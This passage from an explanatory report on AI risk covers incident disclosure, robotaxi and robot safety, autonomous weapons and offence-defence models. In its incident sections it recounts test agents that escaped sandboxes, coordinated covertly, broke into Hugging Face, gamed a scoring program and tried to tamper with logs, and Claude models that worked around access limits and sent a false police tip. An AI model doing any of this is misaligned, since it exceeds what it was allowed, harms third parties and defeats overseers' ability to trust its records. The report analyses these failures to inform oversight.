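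The findings about autonomy are less reliable. The models' ratings matched less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it, and Perez settled the contested cases himself. It was also hard to judge whether a stop was available but unused or missing altogether, and he counted many doubtful cases as available, so the figure of 47 may be too high. He had not planned the comparison of legal and technical gaps by autonomy in advance, and calls it exploratory. The study also classed none of the 1,213 incidents as impossible to stop even in principle, which is surprising and suggests a broad definition of what is possible.

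Reporting bias is a bigger problem than coding. The database includes only publicly reported incidents, and a system that an operator stops in time rarely makes the news. The share of all incidents without a stop is therefore probably lower than the 80% found among reported ones. The median incident also dates from 2024, when far fewer companies used AI agents.

### What companies tell investors

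In a larger study, *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared AI incidents with what the companies involved told investors in SEC filings. They started with 9,001 incidents from three databases, including the one Perez used, and found 1,901 for which a company had filed reports both before and after the incident.

In half of the 1,901 cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not do so in its next regular filing. Companies reported the incident themselves in only 33 cases, or 1.7%. The study did not record whether anyone stopped the systems, so it can't be used to check Perez's 80%. It does suggest that outsiders will seldom learn of an incident from a company's filings, so detection often depends on victims, journalists and regulators.

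A company that leaves an incident out of its filings may not be hiding it. Companies must disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a single incident rarely matters to a company the size of Alphabet. Disclosure has also improved. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The exception is harm to society at large, such as disinformation, where the share was 98%. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is probably because such harms cost the companies little. If so, companies also have little financial reason to pay reviewers to prevent them.

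The coders agreed much more closely than those in Perez's study, with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk. But both coders were Claude models, and models from one company tend to share errors. A human coder's check of 100 incidents is more reassuring, with a kappa of 0.92. Naming a type of risk is probably also easier than judging whether someone could have stopped a system.

Like Perez's data, these incidents come mostly from media coverage. The study also leaves out companies that did not file with the SEC, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026, both published accounts of what their agents did during tests.

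### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). About 1,200 agents ran in separate sandboxes, meant to isolate them from each other and the internet. But the agents began to communicate, and some broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

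The best account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. According to Perez's summary of their report, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

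The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that within four hours they had found a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the results, and also tried to tamper with the logs. This case supports Perez's recommendation to keep important records where an agent can't change them, since investigators can't reconstruct an attack from records that the attacker has edited.

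A person could not have approved every step. Axios reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, of which Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000. Spread evenly over 48 hours, the reconstructed actions alone would come to about one every ten seconds. A person might have been able to approve each new connection to the outside world, because there should have been no such connections.

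Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion and ended it without knowing where it came from. By Perez's account, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If that is right, the company had a suitable safeguard but did not use it in a test of its models' hacking skills, where it was badly needed.

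### A false tip to the police

Anthropic had similar containment failures. In July, it disclosed that Claude had broken into three companies' systems during tests, and two of the companies had not noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

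Anthropic had found these three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. The scan missed some transcripts, and in August the company discovered a fourth case, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million isn't a useful estimate of how inclined models are to break into systems, because a model without an internet connection had no opportunity to do so. The fourth case does show that an intrusion can go unnoticed for seven months even when the developer has a full record of it.

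On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies, and had got around limits on its access. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. The company judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact.

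The Philadelphia police were more concerned about one of them. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form there suggesting that it might have information about a case (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). A spam filter or a staff member marked the tip as spam, and it never reached detectives.

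Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the form. The police had not known about the tip until then and had to search their records to find it. A human approver would very probably have prevented the error in this case, because it was obvious that a program testing web pages had no evidence about a murder.

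The false tip wasted little police time, and the known damage from the attack on Hugging Face seems limited. All these cases happened in tests or internal use, often with the usual safeguards removed, so they don't show how often agents misbehave for ordinary customers. Developers also keep unusually complete records of their tests, while a small business whose agent sent a false tip might never find out.

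But control had little to do with keeping the damage small. One form ended up in spam, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently focused more on their test scores than on the platform. Agents with a more destructive aim would have had the same access for the same few days. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last such warning.

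*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This takes much less work than having people approve every action, and it works even if nobody is watching. Many customers can't easily do the same because they use agents to fill in forms and buy things on the web.

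## Acting in the physical world

AI systems that move things can hurt people directly, and often permanently. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police could have harmed someone only if a detective had believed it, but a self-driving car can hit a cyclist without anyone acting on its output. Physical injuries also can't be reversed the way OpenAI reversed a faulty ChatGPT update, by going back to the old version in about a day.

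Physical autonomy therefore raises *d*, the damage per harmful action in the formula from the first section. It also undermines the assumption that harm ends when the system stops.

### When stopping is not safe

An AI agent that issues refunds does no further harm once its owner switches it off, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a pile-up, and a robot that loses power while holding an engine block may drop it on someone. Designers of such machines therefore have to choose a safe state, such as a car parked at the roadside or a load resting on the floor, and the machine has to keep operating until it reaches that state.

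That last movement can itself go wrong. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as a car should after most collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) names this as one of two crashes that were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless-car programmes. In the other, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

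Where it is safe to stop depends on the surroundings, which vary more than any test can. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes how Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, keeps running into situations its cars have no set response for as it expands to 15 US cities. On 4 July 2026, one of its cars drove over a lit firework and caught fire (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*), a hazard that a test engineer might well not have anticipated.

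### Machines are harder to copy than software

OpenAI could start 1,200 agents for a test in July because it had the computers to run them. Putting 1,200 more robots to work takes a factory, a lot of money and probably months. Each robot needs electricity and repairs, and can be in only one place.

*What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoid robots in 2024 and cites a forecast of around 82,000 for this year. About 5 million industrial robots are already in use, but most of them repeat one task, such as spray-painting cars.

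The need for power also limits the stop time. Digit 5, a humanoid robot that the American company Agility Robotics introduced in September, runs for 90 minutes on a charge. If one went out of control and nobody could get near enough to switch it off, it would stop within that time, whereas a computer worm has no such limit.

These limits apply to the machines but not to the software inside them. A company with 100,000 robots can introduce a fault into all of them overnight with a software update. Physical limits also cause failures. After the fireworks on 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco. Some ran out of charge and had to wait for tow trucks, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, which found no reports of injuries.

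### What 99% reliability means

Rachman and colleagues consider a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day. It makes 100 mistakes a day. They point out that these mistakes could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

Most of the hundred mistakes would probably hurt nobody, since a robot that tidies a ward will mostly fail by dropping towels or putting them on the wrong shelf. If one mistake in 10,000 injures someone, each robot causes an injury every 100 days, and a fleet of 1,000 causes ten a day. To get down to one injury per robot every ten years, the manufacturer has to make injuries 36.5 times rarer. It could raise the success rate from 99% to 99.97%, or keep it at 99% and make the robot lighter and slower, so that only one mistake in 365,000 injures someone.

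A success rate alone doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake. Suppose a factory robot packs car parts correctly in 96% of its attempts. That is better than it sounds beside the 99% in the example, because each attempt involves many movements. If packing a part takes 20 movements, and any mistake ruins the attempt, a robot with 99% reliable movements succeeds only 82% of the time. To reach 96%, each movement has to be about 99.8% reliable. But the success rate counts putting a part in the wrong box the same as swinging an arm into the space where somebody was standing.

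General-purpose AI models can now control robots, even though they weren't built specifically for that. Rachman and colleagues call this ability astonishing and report that many roboticists wonder whether a turning point is near. If the models become reliable enough, developers could get robots to do useful work without years of specialised training.

Hardware is also a limit. Rachman and colleagues describe today's more versatile robots as glitchy, with hands far clumsier than human ones, and note that an advanced humanoid may be unable to cope with a strong wind. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, expects robots to be part of daily life within five to ten years. Three years ago, he would have said they probably wouldn't arrive in his lifetime.

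### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

Robotaxis are the best-measured case of physical autonomy, because US companies must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and Waymo also publishes its mileage. The newest peer-reviewed comparison is *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted it, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026).

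Scanlon and colleagues counted Waymo's crashes over 127 million miles without a human driver, up to September 2025. To compare them with human drivers' crashes, they combined 2023 police reports from the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with traffic data and calculated crash rates for each time of day and day of the week. The time of day matters because people crash two to six times as often per mile between midnight and 4 a.m. as they do on average, and Waymo's cars do an unusually large share of their driving at night.

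Compared with people driving in the same places at the same times, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (95% range 77% to 88%) and 90% fewer that caused serious or fatal injuries. Adjusting for time and place favors Waymo because it makes the human crash rate 1.41 to 1.71 times as high. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be between 69% and 75%.

A company's study of its own cars deserves some suspicion, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, reached a similar result with a different method. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS read the reports of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024. Many were minor scrapes that a human driver would not report to the police, so the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.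 They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo cars.

| Comparison | Who ran it | Driverless miles | Injury crashes compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and colleagues | Waymo | 127 million | 82% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | IIHS | 50 million | 81% fewer |
| Waymo's running totals to June 2026 | Waymo | 271 million | 82% fewer |

The three overlap because they draw on the same federal crash reports and the same company's mileage. Insurance claims are a more independent source. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

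Some of the difference in injuries arises because a robotaxi can crash with nobody inside. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the more severe crashes of driverless cars from several companies and found that 28% injured someone, against 66% for human drivers. Excluding the empty cars raised the 28% to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap. Having no passenger to injure is a real advantage, but Teoh and colleagues point out that it may be lost if robotaxis add traffic to the roads.

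Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of all kinds than human drivers, a difference that empty cars can't explain. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes. The cars are particularly good at not hitting the vehicle in front, with a rate of rear-ending others 91% lower than people's. Their rate of being rear-ended was 40% lower.

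Nobody can yet say much about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crash in the 50 million miles of the IIHS study, but human drivers in those areas had only about one per 45 million miles, so a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same result. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a better record than human drivers doesn't make a car safe, because the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive.

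The results don't carry over to other companies' self-driving software either. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the route-planning part of Autoware Universe, a free self-driving program, in simulated traffic and estimated that it crashed about 2,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver.

### When a whole fleet fails

None of the three Waymo comparisons includes freeways, where the company had its most public failures of 2026. In June, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could fail to recognise construction zones and closed ramps. ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, all the recalled cars had the flaw.

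The fix was evidently not enough, because on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of its cars had entered the same construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing the traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that no car collided with anything. The company then stopped using freeways in its other markets too, and safety problems had now halted its freeway rides in California twice that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

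Later that month Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 cars, because they could enter closed freeway lanes and didn't always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The repair was a software update, so the cars didn't have to go back to a workshop. Identical copies are usually easier to repair in this way, because the same fix works on all of them. But they also share faults, so if three of them pass the same barrier, it is natural to suspect the software driving them, whereas a police officer would suspect bad signs if three human drivers had done it.

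A fleet can also do damage by stopping. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at about the same time in the city of Wuhan. Some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes because they couldn't open the doors or were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), the source for this account, appeared on a website for odd news but cites the city's traffic police. This was a common-cause failure of the kind described earlier, but the failed cars also remained in the road. When so many cars stop at once, they can block the ambulances and tow trucks that would normally deal with a breakdown.

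So far, robotaxis have probably prevented many more injuries than these failures have caused. Waymo estimates that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes over the 127 million miles than human drivers would have had. A fault could cancel that out in one day only if it made about one in 12 cars in today's fleet injure somebody. Nothing like this has happened, but it is hard to rule out. A bad update or an attacker with control of the update system could reach every car, whereas human drivers have no comparable way of all failing at once. Safe miles driven with the old software, however many, would not be evidence that the new software is safe.

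### How factories learned to live with robots

The first robots to kill people did not use AI. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the death of Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan on 25 January 1979. The automated inventory system had a problem, so Williams climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. A one-ton transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him from behind, and half an hour passed before anyone found him.

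In 1981, Kenji Urada was repairing a robot arm at a Japanese factory. Unhooking the safety fence around it would have cut the power, but he jumped over the fence instead and accidentally set the arm moving. His colleagues couldn't stop it because they didn't know how to work the controls or that opening the fence would turn it off. Three years later, an American worker crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, three weeks after finishing a one-week robotics course. The back end of a robot, which he had apparently thought was safe, crushed him.

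Robot-related deaths at work are rare. Larry Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 in 26 years, many of them during maintenance. Nobody knows exactly how many deaths fences prevented, but in all three of Posch's cases the victim had entered a space meant only for the robot.

The main international standard, ISO 10218, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation around it. The simplest protection is a cage with a gate that cuts the power when somebody opens it. Where people and robots share a space, engineers can limit how hard the robot can hit or squeeze someone. Speed matters a lot because a robot arm moving half as fast carries a quarter of the energy.

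Another method is to have the robot slow down or stop when someone comes near. The distance it needs is calculated much like a car's braking distance. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, its arm is moving towards them at 1 metre per second, and the robot needs half a second to detect them and stop. Together, the person and the arm cover (1.6 + 1) × 0.5 = 1.3 metres. The robot must therefore react while the person is at least 1.3 metres away, plus some margin for sensor errors.

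### Which protections suit robots that learn

A cage protects people no matter what the software does, so it works as well for a learning robot as for an older one. But it also removes most of the reason for having a versatile robot. Agility's earlier humanoids had to work behind barriers, and its chief business officer says nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a plexiglass enclosure (Claims Journal, 2026, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*).

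Force limits built into a robot's motors also hold whatever the software does. But a robot that can carry 50 pounds, as Digit 5 can, is strong enough to hurt someone. In a home or hospital, other dangers may be greater than force. Rachman and colleagues begin their essay with a care-home resident who asks a robot for a nice hot bath. If the robot made the water scalding, it could badly injure the resident without touching them.

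The emergency stop transfers least well from fixed robots to legged ones. Cutting the power to an arm bolted to the floor usually makes it safe, but a two-legged robot without power falls over and may land on the person who pressed the button. Digit 5, a legged robot, instead stops or sits down when its sensors detect someone too close. This is a sensible safe state, but reaching it depends on the sensors and software working. Claims Journal reports that legged humanoids are still less predictable than similar robots on wheels and pose a bigger risk near people.

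An old industrial arm repeats the same path all day, so an engineer can check the path once and put a fence around it. A robot that learns may never make exactly the same movement twice. Alur and colleagues explain that engineers traditionally proved that a machine would stay within a set of safe states, such as a drone never touching the ceiling. Cameras and learned controllers make such proofs very difficult, because nobody can describe mathematically what every possible person looks like to a camera. One answer is to let the learned software choose the movements but have a simpler program enforce a speed limit near people. Engineers can check the simpler program properly, although it still needs accurate information about where the people are.

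While a fleet of robots is small, its safety record is weak evidence that the robots are safe. Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours. Even if they had injured nobody in that time, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that they injure someone less than once in about 22,000 hours, which is 11 years of full-time work for one person. Few employers would accept a worker who might injure somebody every 11 years. Most or all of those hours also come from robots working behind barriers, so they provide little evidence of how safe the robots would be without barriers.

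Companies are moving ahead before the standards are ready. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside cages within 18 months and finds that the rules for them are far from ready. He warns that a polished demonstration shows what a robot can do in ideal conditions, but not in rare, confusing ones. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, whom he interviewed, thinks humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in collecting and learning from their failures. iMerit has an interest in selling such data, but the gap between 65,000 hours and 271 million miles supports his point.

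### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once somebody has activated it. Because its purpose is to do harm, making it more reliable doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Navies have used the American Phalanx gun since 1980. It can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself, because a sailor would have only seconds to aim. The Israeli Harpy drone circles over an area and dives into enemy radars when they switch on.

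Attacks on people are harder to document, because wreckage rarely shows whether a person or a program made the final decision. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that the drones could attack without a data link to their operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had killed anyone it had selected by itself.

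The war in Ukraine provides clearer evidence of partial autonomy. Both sides have used drones that a pilot steers towards a target until software takes over for the last part of the flight, so that the drone still arrives if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar (2025) reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that this guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. A person still chooses the target, but once jamming cuts the link, the pilot can't call the drone back if the target turns out to be civilian.

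Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, worries most about how such systems might react to each other. In *Army of None* (2018), he describes a possible "flash war", analogous to the stock market's flash crash. In this scenario, two hostile countries have autonomous systems patrolling near each other. Each side keeps its systems' rules secret, so nobody can test how they interact. One system misreads a movement and fires, the other responds as programmed, and the fighting escalates before any commander understands what started it. A stock exchange can pause trading and cancel the worst trades, but no outside authority can pause a war or reverse its deaths.

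There might be very little time to stop an exchange of attacks from escalating. Suppose each side answers an attack within two seconds, with twice as many weapons. If the first shot is a single missile, the tenth salvo has 512, and the order to launch it goes out within 18 seconds of the first. In practice, each side would run out of weapons, and the weapons would take time to reach their targets. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs more than half a minute to cover a kilometre. That delay gives commanders a chance to call off an attack if they still have a working link to the weapons. Cyberattacks would give them much less time.

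Defenders of these weapons reply that people still set the limits. A commander decides where a system may operate, for how long, against what kinds of target and with how many weapons. US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents also agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments have strong reasons to avoid starting a war by accident, and a system that needs permission to return fire can't take part in a flash war.

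This is a good reply if the limits are tight and commanders keep them that way. But each commander sets limits in advance without knowing the enemy's, and two sensible sets of limits can still combine badly, as the trading firms' separate decisions did in 2010. The US policy also doesn't require a person to approve each attack. If one side's systems fire faster, the other side has a reason to loosen its own rules, particularly if it expects to lose its weapons in the first minute.

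Requiring human approval may also prevent less harm than expected. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile. The Patriot crew had seconds to decide and fired, killing both men on the jet. The US Defense Science Board later found that Patriot operators had been taught to trust the software. The crew could have prevented the deaths by holding fire, but they would have had to doubt a system that was usually right.

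Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the *Science* paper discussed in the first section, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, because the number an attacker can launch no longer depends on the number of people available to operate them. Flying ten thousand ordinary attack drones at once takes thousands of pilots, some of whom might tell a journalist about the plan or refuse to fire on a crowd. The same number of autonomous drones might need only one operator. At an illustrative price of $1,000 each, they would cost $10 million, which many armed groups and some individuals could afford.

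The attacker would still have to buy, store, charge and transport 10,000 machines without anyone noticing, and defenders could shoot some of them down. These obstacles are considerable for a small group but much smaller for a government that already has warehouses and trucks. Using machines would also spare such a government any worry it might have about whether its soldiers would obey.

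## Whether harm grows in step with capability

Each property described so far makes an AI system more dangerous if nothing else changes, but other things usually do. As AI models got better at reading code, they made it much cheaper to find ways into websites, whereas driverless cars have improved enough at driving that they now injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Bengio and colleagues wrote in *Science* that more capable systems have larger impacts, but they didn't say how much larger, or whether harmful impacts grow as fast as useful ones.

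### Four possible shapes

The table gives four simple ways in which harm, *H*, could depend on capability, *c*. They are sketches with no data behind them.

| Shape | Sketch |
|---|---|
| Proportional | *H* = *k* × *c*, where *k* is a constant |
| Jump | *H* is near zero until *c* reaches some level, then large |
| Levelling off | *H* = *k* × *c* until something else becomes the bottleneck, then constant |
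| Rise and fall | *H* = amount of use × error rate, where use grows with *c* and the error rate falls |

Harm is proportional to capability when each improvement adds about as much harm as the one before. Suppose an image editor like Grok's produces a convincing fake nude in 30% of attempts. If an upgrade raises this to 60% and people make the same number of attempts, the number of convincing fakes doubles.

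Harm can jump even when capability improves steadily, because many attacks fail unless every step succeeds. If an attack takes 20 steps and a system gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the attack about 1% of the time. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the attack about 12% of the time, and at 99% per step this rises to about 82%.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, saw something like this when it tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, an imitation company network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's designers had not deliberately planted any way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, completed 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, and that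 GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12. The tests covered only one network, with the models' safeguards switched off, so this jump in capability doesn't show that harm jumped too.

A gradual fall in the cost of attacks can also cause a sudden jump in harm. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, start from the idea that criminals attack a company only if they expect to gain more than they spend. Suppose an attack on a small firm brings in $500 on average. If it takes $2,000 worth of a skilled person's time, such firms aren't worth attacking, and that remains true if better tools cut the cost to $600. If the cost falls to $400, all of them become worth attacking. Real firms differ in what they have to steal, so in practice harm would rise more gradually.

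Harm levels off when something other than capability limits attackers. Murphy and Stone note that a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory and a radiological weapon requires radioactive material, whereas a cyberattack needs only a laptop. The uplift trial fits this, since most novices failed even with AI and a stocked laboratory. But this limit isn't permanent. If more laboratories carried out experiments to order, for example, a novice's lack of laboratory skill would matter less.

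As a system improves, harm can rise and then fall if people's trust in it grows faster than its reliability at first and more slowly later. Suppose a system gets 20% of its tasks wrong and people trust it with 100 tasks, so it makes 20 errors. When its error rate falls to 5%, they give it 1,000 tasks, and it makes 50 errors. When the rate falls to 0.1%, they give it 10,000 tasks, and it makes 10. Whether total harm falls depends on both how reliable the system becomes and how much people use it.

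One system can follow several of these curves. A better coding model might cause fewer accidental outages and also make thousands of small firms worth attacking.

### Why several gains multiply

The formula from the first section multiplies the number of copies, their speed and the damage per harmful action. Suppose an upgrade makes each copy 50% faster, and in response the operator runs 50% more copies and gives each one jobs with 50% more money at stake. Losses would then be 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 times as large, rather than the 2.5 times that adding the three increases would give. To keep losses where they were, the new version would have to cut its error rate by 70%.

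The number of copies of a system, their speed and the damage each action can do often increase together because the same improvements raise all three. If each grew in proportion to capability, doubling capability would multiply harm by eight. That is a strong assumption, but it shows how a modest improvement could cause a much larger increase in harm.

Multiplication also means that reducing one factor to nearly zero removes most of the harm. In some tests, Claude broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were also skilled at hacking and ran without their usual safeguards. Without an internet connection, the same skill and faults would have harmed nobody outside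 the tests.

### When attackers and defenders both improve

The offence-defence balance is how much defenders must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by attackers. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that this ratio changes as both sides spend more. They expect extra spending to favour attackers when total investment is low and defenders when it is high. People often treat the ratio as fixed, assuming that if $3 million of attack cancels $1 million of defence, $6 million cancels $2 million.

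An invader can go around a wall that covers half a border, so a wall twice as long is much more than twice as valuable. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not extend along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost. They think the war of 1940 might have gone noticeably better for the defence if both sides had had twice the resources.

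Flaws in software work similarly. Imagine a program with *N* undiscovered flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them separately, and the attacker can use any flaw that the defender hasn't found. With effort measured so that one unit finds one flaw on average, the expected number of usable flaws is:

**usable flaws = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N**

Here *A* is the attacker's effort and *D* is the defender's. The formula uses min, the smaller of two numbers, because nobody can find more flaws than there are. The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender has missed. The table applies the formula to a program with ten flaws.

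| Attacker's effort | Defender makes the same effort | Defender makes half the effort | Defender does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If there are ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find one, they rarely find the same one, so the defender's work makes little difference. When each finds five, the defender has already found half of the attacker's five. When each finds all ten, the attacker has none left to use. A defender who puts in half the attacker's effort also reaches that point eventually, but the period before it is much worse.

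Better AI tools have the same effect as extra effort by both attackers and defenders, even if neither spends more money. In this model, AI that finds software flaws would make software less safe at first and safer later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a ground invasion, where the defender's front line has gaps until there are enough troops to cover it. They think the pattern may also hold for defence against drone swarms, but probably not for missile defence.

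In the model, nobody adds new flaws, whereas real developers change their programs all the time. Defenders would have to find flaws faster than developers create them. The two sides' discoveries are also unrelated in the model. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that these discoveries might overlap more when automated tools make them than when people do, which would help defenders. If both sides found flaws in exactly the same order, an attacker who put in the same effort as the defender would find nothing the defender had missed. The PHP case is a small hint of such overlap, because Calif and Wiz found the same flaw with the help of the same OpenAI model.

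But after the flaws were found, the PHP developers needed time to prepare the fixes, and everyone who ran PHP then had to install them.

### Defenders who fall behind

Murphy and Stone argue that many organisations won't make the investment that the optimistic case requires. These "trailing-edge organizations", as they call them, run old software, have too few security staff, and often install fixes late. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained any staff in security in the past year.

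The neglect is partly sensible. There are more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals, so a small firm could reasonably hope to be left alone, and its customers bear much of the cost of a breach. The neglect stops being sensible if AI does the work of skilled criminals, but Murphy and Stone expect many firms to learn this by being attacked. These firms are in the last column of the table, where harm rises until the attacker has found everything.

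The NCSC found that ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of the attacks of autumn 2026, so the attacks are better evidence for this argument than for the idea that defence has become impossible.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, finds a problem even for companies that do invest. In his model, attackers use AI both to make their attacks stronger and to learn how to get past whatever defences they meet. Leaving out a factor for the quality of the defender's warning signals, the chance of a breach is:

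**chance of a breach = q × h / (q × h + (1 − q) × (1 + e × d))**

Here *q* is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, *h* is how much AI strengthens the attack, *d* is the defender's investment in AI, and *e* is how effective each unit of that investment is. Suppose *q* is 20%, and *h* and *e* both start at 1. If the defender invests 4 units, the chance of a breach falls to 4.8%. If the attacker then adopts AI, doubling *h* and halving *e*, the chance rises to 14.3%. It would have risen to 9.1% if *e* had stayed at 1.

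The defender is still much better off than with no AI defence, when the chance would be 33%. But its advantage shrinks as it invests more, because attackers then gain more by learning to evade the defence. Bono's model isn't based on data from real attacks, so we can't use it to estimate how much the advantage shrinks.

A company with hundreds of systems to protect may also spread its defences too thin. In the model, this disadvantage disappears if a warning from one system improves detection on all the others. Companies could also warn each other, but each benefits from the others' reports whether or not it contributes. Bono therefore expects them to share too little, though he bases this on general economics rather than the model.

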